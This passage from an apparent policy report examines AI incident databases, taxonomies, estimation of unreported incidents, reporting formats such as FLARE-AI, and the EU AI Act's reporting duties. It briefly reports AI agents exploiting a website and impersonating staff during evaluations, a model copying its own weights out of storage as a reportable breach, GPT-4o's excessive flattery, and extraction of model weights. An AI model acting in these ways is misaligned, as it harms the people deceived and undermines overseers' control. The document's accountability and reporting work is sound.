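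The Taiwanese scam shows why one taxonomy would not be enough. CSET's would presumably record a tangible financial loss, and MIT's would classify the scam as malicious use. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy would add little, because the voice software apparently did what the scammers wanted. That taxonomy would be the most useful of the three for the chatbot that gave bad advice about ibuprofen, if somebody knew why the model had failed.

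In 2024, CSET's taxonomy covered 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents, and the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covered 188. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that there was still no taxonomy covering the full database. A researcher who wants to know what share of all incidents involved a physical injury must first classify the unclassified incidents.

### What the editors find hard

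In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) searched the database for cases that were hard to handle under their own rules. They run the database, so the study is a frank list of problems rather than an outside audit.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The editors could not tell exactly when the algorithm became part of the process. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, or whether it ended for a child who grew up away from home. The database lists the scandal as one incident, but the editors could have listed a separate incident for each family.

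Repeated harms raise a similar problem. Cars of the same model may crash for different reasons, such as braking without cause or misreading a sign, but published accounts often lack the technical detail to tell the crashes apart. One entry covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Chatbots can repeat a harm far more often, since a small error rate among millions of users can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. The database's "variant" category was meant for such cases.

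Some harms are hard to identify in any one person. For example, YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted an election's result. No individual viewer was clearly injured, though the effect on public debate may have been serious. The editors include such cases but say they are among the hardest to compare with other incidents.

Some facts about an incident are uncertain because a company has not told the public what it knows, such as which model it used or how many people were affected. A reporting law would fix this, but it would not recover facts that nobody knows because the logs were too thin or someone destroyed them. Even complete logs may not settle whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting would still leave gaps, and they recommend recording how certain each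 fact is, as the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy does.

The October 2026 edition of the editors' guide deals with the boundary problem by allowing entries to overlap. A disinformation campaign can have one entry, and a notable video within it can have another. This makes the video easier to find, but the total number of entries is not a count of separate events, so anyone doing statistics has to check whether one entry covers part of another.

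### Other public collections

| Collection | Source of entries | Scope | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public documents that anyone can submit and editors review | Harms and near harms | Numbers up to 1828 (November 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions, which its staff review | Incidents and wider controversies | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Incidents and hazards | About 19,565 (December 2026) |
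| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database's reports | Same incidents, with classifications by language models | No separate collection |

AIAAIC has the broadest scope. It covers job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, according to Agarwal and Nene's *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), which is also the source of AIAAIC's count in the table.

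The OECD's monitor has more than ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, mostly because it includes hazards as well as incidents and draws on Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to OECD documentation. In early December, the newest item in the OECD list was a Dutch company's lawsuit against OpenAI for allegedly training ChatGPT on its product database without permission. The OECD counts violations of intellectual property rights as harm. The AI Incident Database's editors would probably reject the case, because their guide excludes events whose only connection with AI is the collection of training data.

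MIT's tracker uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports under five taxonomies, without adding incidents of its own. This is a practical way to deal with the shortage of human classifiers. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested the approach on ten incidents. Two experts first classified the incidents independently, and their agreement on the severity of harm scored only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several models then agreed with the experts' final, negotiated ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That result is encouraging, but the experts' agreement was a low bar and ten incidents is a very small sample. Charts of how the severity of AI incidents has changed deserve caution, whether people or models did the rating.

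Merging the collections would take a lot of work. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the May 2024 versions of the AI Incident Database, which held 657 incidents, and AIAAIC, which held 905. Only six fields matched: the identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. Only AIAAIC recorded the country and sector, and the AI Incident Database recorded who was harmed in a form that AIAAIC lacked.

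The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC's list are not independent, because AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the database's 657 incidents. This affects any estimate of how many incidents both have missed.

### What people use it for

McGregor's 2021 paper describes how people inside companies could use the database. A manager planning an automatic translation feature, for example, could find Incident 72, in which software mistranslated a man's "good morning" as "attack them" and police arrested him. No technical fix could rule out such errors at the time, but the manager could at least label the text clearly as a machine translation.

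Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024. The database's best-documented uses are in journalism, research and policy. McGregor says the Guardian relied on its analysis for a story about deepfake fraud, and that it helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework. Researchers use incident data to check what companies tell investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed in filings to the US securities regulator. The study covers only companies that file with the regulator, so it leaves out OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

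Insurers also have an interest in the database. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, includes the database's counts in an index meant to show how incidents grow relative to use.

It is harder to show that the database has made a product safer. McGregor writes that its work has enabled thousands of researchers, educators and engineers to build better systems, but he does not name a product that a company changed because of an entry. NASA, by contrast, can cite particular fixes, such as the repainted X at Los Angeles airport. The lack of examples may be partly because an engineer who reads about Incident 72 and adds a warning label has no reason to tell the editors.

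### What public sources leave out

An incident can enter the database only after somebody, usually a journalist, has made it public. Editors can also use public documents other than news reports. Of the five latest reports on the home page in mid-November, one came from a news organisation, and the others were notices from a Japanese city, a New York medical college, Slovenia's medical chamber and the research group Epoch AI. Five reports are too few to show a trend.

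Most harms probably never reach the database. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, a proposal for an American government reporting system, judge that incidents in the media are likely a small fraction of the total. Richards and colleagues add that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media do report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, which McGregor co-wrote, find that databases built on news also over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. For example, a benefits system that underpays thousands of people by a few pounds a week may get less coverage than a robotaxi that drives into floodwater, at least until somebody adds up the losses.

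Language and geography skew the record further. In Agarwal and Nene's 2024 data, the eight news sites that supplied the most reports to the AI Incident Database were all American or British, led by the Guardian with 143. The United States accounted for 47% of AIAAIC's incidents. India, with about twenty times Britain's population, had roughly a third as many entries as Britain. Differences in AI use may explain some of this, but hardly all.

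Editors can correct the bias by looking for incidents in places the English-language press ignores, but this creates a different distortion. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, worked backwards through the local press and found events that international media had mostly missed. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which makes a country of fewer than two million people look like one of the world's centres of AI harm. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

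Entries usually lack technical causes. If the daughter of the man with the bleeding stomach took his story to a newspaper, the database could record the app, the advice and the injury. It could name the underlying model only if the newspaper did, because the guide tells editors not to infer a model or developer from business relationships. If the newspaper left the model out, someone searching for other incidents involving it would not find this one. The entry would also omit last month's update and the engineer's warning, the facts most likely to prevent another case.

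Near misses are even rarer. The database's definition includes them, and it contains a few, such as Incident 8, which concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. But the pharmacist who refuses to sell the ibuprofen has no reason to call a journalist, and the journalist would have little to report if she did. NASA's aviation system gets most of its value from such events because it collects reports from the people who see them, while a database of public documents can include them only after someone publishes an account.

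Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw yearly count mixes how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. The trend in TIME could reflect a change in any of the three. Press attention can also distort the count in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that growing public interest in AI produces more reports, but that journalists may lose interest in incidents once they become routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger, in which case the published rise understates the true increase.

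Trends in the database depend heavily on the unit of counting, as a test by Mengesha and colleagues shows. They used a language model to search the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. The model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But some of the 2025 entries described many conversations at once, including one about a statement from OpenAI on its users. When counted by conversation, the estimate rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Three of the 12 entries were safety tests in which researchers deliberately provoked the chatbot. Neither rise is a sensible estimate of how much more dangerous chatbots became in a year.

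The OECD interprets its numbers more carefully. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's news reports into 14 themes and describes how each theme's share of the coverage changes. The OECD openly presents this as a study of media attention, and news data can support such a study.

### Estimating what two lists have missed

There is a standard way to estimate the size of a population from two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count fish and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease. The formula is:

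total = first list × second list ÷ entries in both

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one database records 300 incidents in a year, another records 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database has caught 60 of the second's 200 incidents, or 30%. If the second list is a fair sample of everything that happened, the first has caught about 30% of everything. Its 300 incidents are then 30% of the total, which must be about 1,000:

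300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000

Together the lists contain 440 different incidents (300 + 200 − 60), so about 560 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that appearing in one list makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. Lists that draw on the same news break this assumption. Suppose that 2,000 incidents really happened but the press covered only 500 of them, and that both databases rely entirely on the press. The first again records 300 incidents, which is 60% of those in the news. The second records 200, or 40%. If each picks its stories independently, about 120 incidents will appear in both (60% of 200), and the formula gives:

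300 × 200 ÷ 120 = 500

That is the number of incidents in the news. The other 1,500 could not enter either database, so they do not affect the overlap. The large overlap makes the databases look nearly complete, although together they hold only 380 of the 2,000 incidents.

The estimate could be lower still. Famous stories tend to enter both lists, and editors borrow from each other. AIAAIC, for example, has made 25 submissions to the AI Incident Database. If these effects raised the overlap to 150 and the lists stayed the same length, the estimate would fall to 400, which is lower than the number of incidents in the news.

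Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If one database has a single entry for a disinformation campaign and the other has an entry for each video, a researcher may fail to match them, and the overlap then looks too small. Lists that specialise in different countries have the same effect. So the result is a safe minimum only if the researcher has matched the entries properly and the lists tend to pick up the same kinds of event.

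A third database built from newspapers would do little to solve the problem. A list from a source that does not depend on publicity, such as hospital records or an app firm's complaints inbox, would be much more informative, even if it were short. If a hospital identified 50 injuries to which a chatbot's advice had contributed, and the AI Incident Database contained one of them, that would be some evidence of how much the database misses. This is a strong practical argument for federation. But the hospital would have to ask about chatbots, and both the hospital and the database would have to record enough of the same details to recognise when they had the same case.

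### Accountability without consent

Defenders of public databases can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a public record is valuable even if it is incomplete. A company that fears lawsuits may never disclose its own incidents, but it cannot stop an editor from recording what a court, a newspaper or an injured person has made public. McGregor argued in 2021 that a technology company can no longer proceed in ignorance of bad outcomes once someone has listed and shared them. Croxton and colleagues, who want a government system because the existing ones are too limited for official use, agree that public databases help hold developers to account.

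In Incident 1828, for example, AI agents tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during evaluations run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, in late October 2026. Epoch AI published its own account, and the database had an entry within weeks, neither of which required Trajectory's permission. However, the public record identifies Trajectory but not the models that misbehaved, because Epoch AI had not independently verified which models were involved and so did not name them.

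The defenders are right about accountability. One well-sourced entry can embarrass a company or warn its competitors, whether the database contains 5% of all incidents or 50%. But their reply does not help an insurer setting prices or a regulator deciding which risk is growing fastest, because coverage matters a great deal for both tasks.

A public database also needs money, even if it does not need companies' consent. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that the site had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and that its traffic had outgrown what its servers could handle for free. McGregor is looking for sponsors among businesses that sell AI governance and compliance services, and offers them benefits including "direct input into the development of the database". Such businesses may be easier to work with than AI developers, but they gain customers when AI looks risky, so the editors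 will need to keep sponsors out of decisions about what counts as an incident. Croxton and colleagues would avoid dependence on sponsors by having Congress establish and fund a national system, at an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year.

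## A common report format: the OECD's criteria and FLARE-AI

Suppose a hospital has a record of the man who bled after taking ibuprofen, and the AI Incident Database has an entry based on a newspaper story about him. Checking whether the two describe the same event means comparing them field by field, which requires a shared schema. Both records need fields for the app and the date, and the date must mean the same thing in each. The hospital would probably enter the day it admitted him, while the newspaper would probably give the day he asked his question, four days earlier.

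An identifier saves the next analyst from repeating the comparison. Software security has had identifiers since 1999, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, but it is less obvious what to number in AI. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) proposed a reporting scheme for AI security incidents in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, which they have since revised. In it, they point out that one vulnerability can lead to many incidents and that one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. The same is true of other flaws. The model's weakness on drug interactions could injure patients through three apps, and each injury might also depend on an app's failure to filter medical questions. So flaws and incidents need separate numbers, with links between them. Bieringer and colleagues want a governing body to issue the numbers, like the authorities that number software vulnerabilities.

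The rules for spotting duplicates depend on the same distinction. If the chatbot gives a second patient the same bad advice and he bleeds too, the second report describes the same flaw but a different injury. A database that merges the two reports undercounts the injuries, but keeping them separate may count the same flaw twice.

The collections also need rules on who may see what. A hospital cannot publish a patient's details, and a developer will not want attackers to learn of a weakness before the developer has fixed it. These rules make matching harder. If the hospital removes the date, the town and the man's age before it shares the record, nobody can connect the record with the newspaper story.

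### What the OECD requires

The OECD's 2025 common framework supplies only the schema. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database and three of the OECD's own projects (a system for classifying AI, a portal for product recalls and the news monitor). They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 they thought necessary to describe an incident properly. Because three of the sources were the OECD's own, a criterion could count as common even if no outside body used it.

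Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are compulsory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it are all optional. The OECD wants anyone to be able to report, and a short compulsory list helps people like the man's daughter, who does not know which model the app uses. But an analyst needs these details most when deciding whether two reports describe the same event. Two reports that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice could both be complete under these rules without showing whether one person was hurt or two. The framework lets national authorities make more criteria compulsory. Any country that plans to exchange reports should probably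 require the date and the system, and accept "unknown" as an answer.

The form also requires the submitter's email address and affiliation, so the developer's engineer could not use it without identifying herself.

The third compulsory criterion, how the system is related to the incident, has six options. The system may have caused the incident directly, contributed to it or failed to act. The incident may also have resulted from overreliance or misuse, human error, or a failure to comply with the law. Reporters can choose more than one option, which is sensible, but people with different interests will choose differently. The daughter would choose "direct cause" because the chatbot gave a wrong answer. The app firm could choose overreliance. The OECD's example of overreliance, in which a doctor accepts the wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool, is close to this case. A count of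 incidents by cause would therefore partly reflect who filled in the forms.

The framework defines the data in a report and lets each country build its own form. Longpre and colleagues note that some countries, including the Netherlands, already use the framework to share information internally.

### Three formats compared

Dixon and Frase followed their proposal for hybrid reporting with *AI Incidents* (CSET, January 2025), which lists what a compulsory report should contain: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. The list applies to near misses as well as harm, and draws on reporting in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity.

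Sidhu and colleagues compared the CSET and OECD formats with the European Commission's template for companies that must report serious incidents under the AI Act.

| | European Commission | CSET | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Start, end and detection dates | Also covers timing | Date of first known occurrence (optional) |
| System | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | System cards, model cards and datasheets | Name and version, breadth of deployment, autonomy, interaction with other systems (all optional) |
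| Cause | Open questions at first, with the root cause left to the final report | Detailed categories from the start | Six categories, with optional questions about the data and the model |
| Impact | Mainly effects on users | Severity, frequency, whether the harm can be remedied and whether people could opt out | Many affected groups, including children, businesses and trade unions |

The Commission's template has the most date fields but does not define them. The "end date" in the chatbot case could be the day the developer corrected the model or the day the man left hospital. Sidhu and colleagues add that a form should let people mark a date as known, estimated or unknown.

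The system fields show that the three organisations had different products in mind. A serial number and a firmware version identify a medical scanner well, but they are less useful for a chatbot whose model another company changed last month. Model cards, which describe a model's purpose and test results, give an investigator more information, but they would help with the chatbot only if the developer had updated the card along with the model.

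Some of the differences come from disagreement about what a report is for. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish reports that support an analysis of causes, those that only identify incidents worth investigating, and those that reveal patterns across many cases. The Commission can start with open questions because the law gives companies time to investigate and file again. The OECD's fixed categories make it easier to compare thousands of reports from people who may never file again. A program can copy a date from one format to another, but a person or a model has to interpret a company's description of what went wrong to fit it into one of the OECD's categories.

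### How far the standards have got

Standards bodies are turning the OECD's criteria into a machine-readable format. In March 2026 ETSI, a European standards organisation, published two specifications. One of them, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), rewrites the 29 criteria as a record in JSON, a plain-text format that programs use to exchange data. It keeps the seven compulsory fields and adds one for the specification's version.

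The other specification covers how people would find such records. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a directory in which each entry gives a collection's name, its address, whom to contact and, optionally, who may see it. Anyone can host or copy the directory, and a closed group can keep its own. ETSI took the idea from Global CVE, a decentralised system for numbering software vulnerabilities. This is the technical proposal closest to McGregor's idea of federation, because every organisation keeps its own records and nobody runs a central store.

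Part 1 of the specifications defines an AI incident identifier as a string that uniquely identifies an incident, but neither record format has a field for it. Two databases could follow both documents exactly and exchange all their records, and their operators still couldn't tell which incidents appeared in both. Each new collection would need its own numbering, including the flaw database that H.R. 9333, a bill in the US Congress, would create.

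The drafting also looks unfinished. The schemas still have "tbd" where their web addresses should be, and the one for incident records is missing commas, so a program would reject it as printed. Its severity scale lists "incident" twice and omits "disaster", the OECD's highest level. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they suggest few people had tried to use the format before ETSI published it.

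Longpre and colleagues listed the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for AI incident reporting, number 25870, as still under development in mid-2026.

### What existing forms ask for

FLARE-AI is a form that people can already fill in. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 older reporting systems. The number of fields ranged from seven on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations.

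The systems also differ in what they cover. Google distinguishes four categories of attack through prompts, but its reward programme for security flaws accepts only three. Recipients said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide how urgently to act. This question appeared on only two forms, Google's and that of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software companies handle security flaws.

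A researcher whose discovery affects many companies' models therefore has to repeat a lot of work. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Some researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

### How FLARE-AI works

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted detail. As a compromise, the form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions that fit the case.

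The form begins with three questions. The first is whether the flaw has already caused harm, and the second is whether someone with bad intent could use it. These two answers sort reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. The third question is whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

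The reporter then describes the system, the flaw and its effects. FLARE-AI classifies harms using categories adapted from AIAAIC's, and flaws using lists of common AI weaknesses from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Each report becomes a JSON-LD file with its own identifier. JSON-LD is a version of JSON that also records links between things, such as a report and the model it concerns.

The sample file in the paper shows how a search can miss a report even when the record is well structured. The file describes how a researcher extracted part of the internal weights of OpenAI models through the company's public interface. The system field names GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to the description, the researcher extracted complete matrices from two other models, ada and babbage. A program that searched the system field for "ada" or "babbage" would not find the report.

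Under the full design, one submission can go to many recipients. If the report names a model, the software adds the model's developer as a recipient. It adds CERT for a security vulnerability and incident databases for harm that has already happened. The reporter can change the selection. Developers receive the full technical details, while public databases receive only what is fit to publish. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, and reporters can download the file and send it themselves.

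When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, the form, the sorting, the downloadable file and the suggested list of recipients all worked. But the software delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and Zhu and colleagues were still building the other connections. Security researchers had tried early versions on real flaws they had found, which led to changes such as an "unknown" option for the model. Nobody had yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It does not prepare filings for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, so a company with a legal duty to report must still file separately.

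### Following one report

In this hypothetical example, all the connections work. A hospital pharmacist tests the health app 20 times, and 14 times she gets the answer that people on warfarin can take ibuprofen. She has not heard of the man with the bleeding stomach. She answers no to FLARE-AI's three questions, so her report is classified as a hazard. She enters the app's name under "system" because she does not know which model it uses.

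As a result, the report may never reach the company that could fix the problem, because the software adds a developer only when the report names a model. Her report also describes neither a security vulnerability nor a harm that has happened, so the rules for CERT and the incident databases do not apply. She chooses AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities that accepts hazards. The small firm behind the app is unlikely to be on FLARE-AI's list, so she emails the file to the firm herself.

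A month later the man's daughter files a report. She answers yes to the first question, so her report counts as a real-world incident and gets a new identifier. She also names only the app and emails the file to the firm. FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to the AI Incident Database too, but the database's editors need a source that supports the essential facts, so they may not act on her account alone. Then a newspaper runs the story, and both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor pick it up.

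| Record | Where it is | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's report | App firm | FLARE-AI number A |
| Copy of the pharmacist's report | AVID | FLARE-AI number A, if AVID keeps it |
| Daughter's report | App firm | FLARE-AI number B |
| Entry from the newspaper story | AI Incident Database | Its own incident number |
| Entry from the same story | OECD monitor | The monitor's own number |

There are now five records of one flaw and one injury, and the shared identifier connects only the first two. Someone who added up the records in every collection would count too many events. The developer could correct the model for every app at once, but it has no record unless the firm passes one on.

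Security researchers who tried the prototypes foresaw part of this problem. They warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that looks for reports with similar meanings instead of identical wording. The paper's summary of major design changes does not include such a tool. It would be hard to add to FLARE-AI itself, which keeps no reports to compare new ones with. Not storing reports protects the people who file them and gives attackers less to steal, but it means each recipient has to look for duplicates among its own copies. Even good matching software could wrongly merge the pharmacist's report with the daughter's, because both describe the same flaw, though only one describes an injury.

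The organisations that coordinate security reports asked for a field for listing where else the reporter has sent the information. This would help the firm find AVID's copy of the pharmacist's report, but it would not help the daughter, because she does not know about the pharmacist.

### Safety and security

Kathrin Grosse, a co-author of the security scheme that Bieringer and colleagues describe, and Sean McGregor argue in *When it comes to AI incidents* that the OECD's framework should not be used unchanged for every incident, because security incidents involve an attacker and need different handling. Their example is a camera that recognises faces. If it repeatedly fails to identify people with certain features as human, it may harm them without anyone intending it. But if people learn to alter their faces so that a home security camera does not detect them, the owner has a security problem.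 A security team would want to know how easy the trick is, how many people know it, how common the camera is and which other products share its components. The OECD's criteria cover little of this, although they include optional fields for how widely a system is deployed and how to reproduce the incident.

Security teams also differ in when they publish. They usually keep a little-known weakness quiet until there is a fix, but if attackers already know about it, a public warning helps everyone else. A team can't make that decision from a report format that leaves out information about attackers. But a security-style form that demands a detailed account of an attack would be a poor way to report a robot that injured a worker or a system that violated someone's rights.

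Grosse and McGregor offer two remedies. One is to extend the OECD's framework with fields that are compulsory only for security incidents. The other is to flag such incidents and handle them in a parallel process. This would include a clear way to transfer a case into that process if an apparent accident turns out to involve a vulnerability.

ETSI noticed the same split between safety and security while preparing its specifications, and its series includes a third part for security. It chose the scheme by Bieringer and colleagues as the basis for this part. The scheme records the attacker's intent, the access rights to each component, the defences in place and whether the incident could affect other systems. This resembles the first remedy because the common record stays the same and the security record adds to it.

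The best reason for a common format is that people often have to report before they know what happened. The pharmacist cannot tell whether the model learned bad medical information by accident or someone tampered with the data behind the app. If safety and security had separate forms, she would have to guess which to use, and a wrong guess could send her report to people with no reason to read it. Grosse and McGregor accept this uncertainty, so they want a way to move cases between safety and security.

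The boundary is also less clear than two forms suggest. The criminals in the Taiwanese romance scam had bad intent, but they used voice-cloning software without attacking it. The scheme by Bieringer and colleagues excludes such offensive uses, and it does not yet cover AI agents. FLARE-AI uses a broader test, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, so it would send some cases that the other scheme excludes down the security path.

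Secrecy is a weaker reason for a separate format, because one record can limit some fields to the developer and leave the rest open to everyone. It is a better reason for handling security reports separately, since a security team may reasonably refuse to put an unfixed weakness into any widely shared system, whatever the access settings. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of flaws would attract attackers. A common core with extra security fields seems better than two formats. The security team could withhold the sensitive fields and still share the identifier, so others could see that an accident and an attack involved the same flaw.

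The extra fields have drawbacks, however. Early readers told Bieringer and colleagues that their scheme was bureaucratic and included questions that reporters could not answer or that companies would not want to answer. People also fill in the same form differently. When three of the researchers independently applied the scheme to five incidents, their answers overlapped by an average of 0.71 on a scale where 1 means identical. ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was about 0.55. The human coders disagreed most about how to classify harm. They also disagreed about whether an incident could happen to other AI systems, which is one of the main things other developers would want to learn from a shared report.

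## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

Reporting is voluntary under the OECD's framework and FLARE-AI, but the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes some reports compulsory. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or sets credit scores. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could spread through the many products built on them.

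Both duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system or model (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name. In the chatbot case, the small firm is the app's provider and the large AI company is the model's provider.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The chapter that contains this duty has applied since 2 August 2025 (*Article 113*). The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce it a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

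Article 73's reporting duty for high-risk systems has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier and postponed much of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. It did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter, but it did postpone the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The amending law does not say what this means for Article 73, but the article probably binds nobody until December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk until then.

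The Act, including its reporting duty, will cover a high-risk system that reached the market before the new dates only if the system's design later changes significantly. A company that has sold a single unit by then can go on selling identical ones without new obligations. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore reject people unlawfully for years without triggering the duty to report, although software that changes often will probably lose the exemption sooner.

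### What companies must report, and when

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

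For high-risk systems, the deadlines are in the Act itself, in the EU AI Act's *Article 73*. For general-purpose models, Article 55 requires only that developers report "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can choose to sign. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable models (Code of Practice) |
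|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Developer of the model |
| To whom | Authority in the country where the incident occurred | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
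| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or breach of rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| Follow-up | Complete report, with no fixed date | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

These deadlines are outer limits, and Article 73 requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused, or probably caused, the harm. A "widespread infringement" is, broadly, a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states. The developers' reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

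A developer that has not signed the Code can show in another way that it complies, so it has no fixed number of days to report a serious incident. Signing gives less legal certainty than companies might expect, because the Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect and creating no presumption that a signatory complies with the Act.

The Act's definition also fits models awkwardly, because it refers only to AI systems. The Code uses the same four kinds of harm and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. A developer must report such a breach even if nobody has been hurt. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, still lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

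The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft that September. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result and gives the patient the wrong treatment. An illness that puts someone in hospital counts as serious harm to health.

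The draft is narrower than the Act on fundamental rights. It would limit reports to breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. A single unfair rejection presumably would not qualify.

### What the final report says about causes

Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it does not mention root causes. Providers are asked for the root cause only in the Commission's template for high-risk systems, as part of the final report.

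The Code is more specific. A developer's first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also covers the developer's response and any recommendations for the authorities. The final report adds a root cause analysis, which must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. The developer must also report any related patterns it finds while monitoring the model after release. In November 2025, the Commission issued a form based on these requirements (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

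Neither the Code nor the draft guidance explains how to find a root cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) criticised an earlier draft of the Code for this, and the final list of contents only partly answers the criticism. The paper recommends that investigators examine the training data, the instructions the system was given, the tools it used and the point at which its reasoning went wrong, as well as the output. This requires activity logs and access to the system, which a short form cannot supply. Even a developer with full access can struggle to find the cause. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and the company could say only that several changes, each seemingly beneficial, may have combined to cause it.

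The final report is due within 60 days of the incident being "resolved", which means that the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with the risk. The 60 days therefore start only once the developer has acted. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, although the updates required every four weeks put some pressure on a slow company.

### How authorities pass reports on

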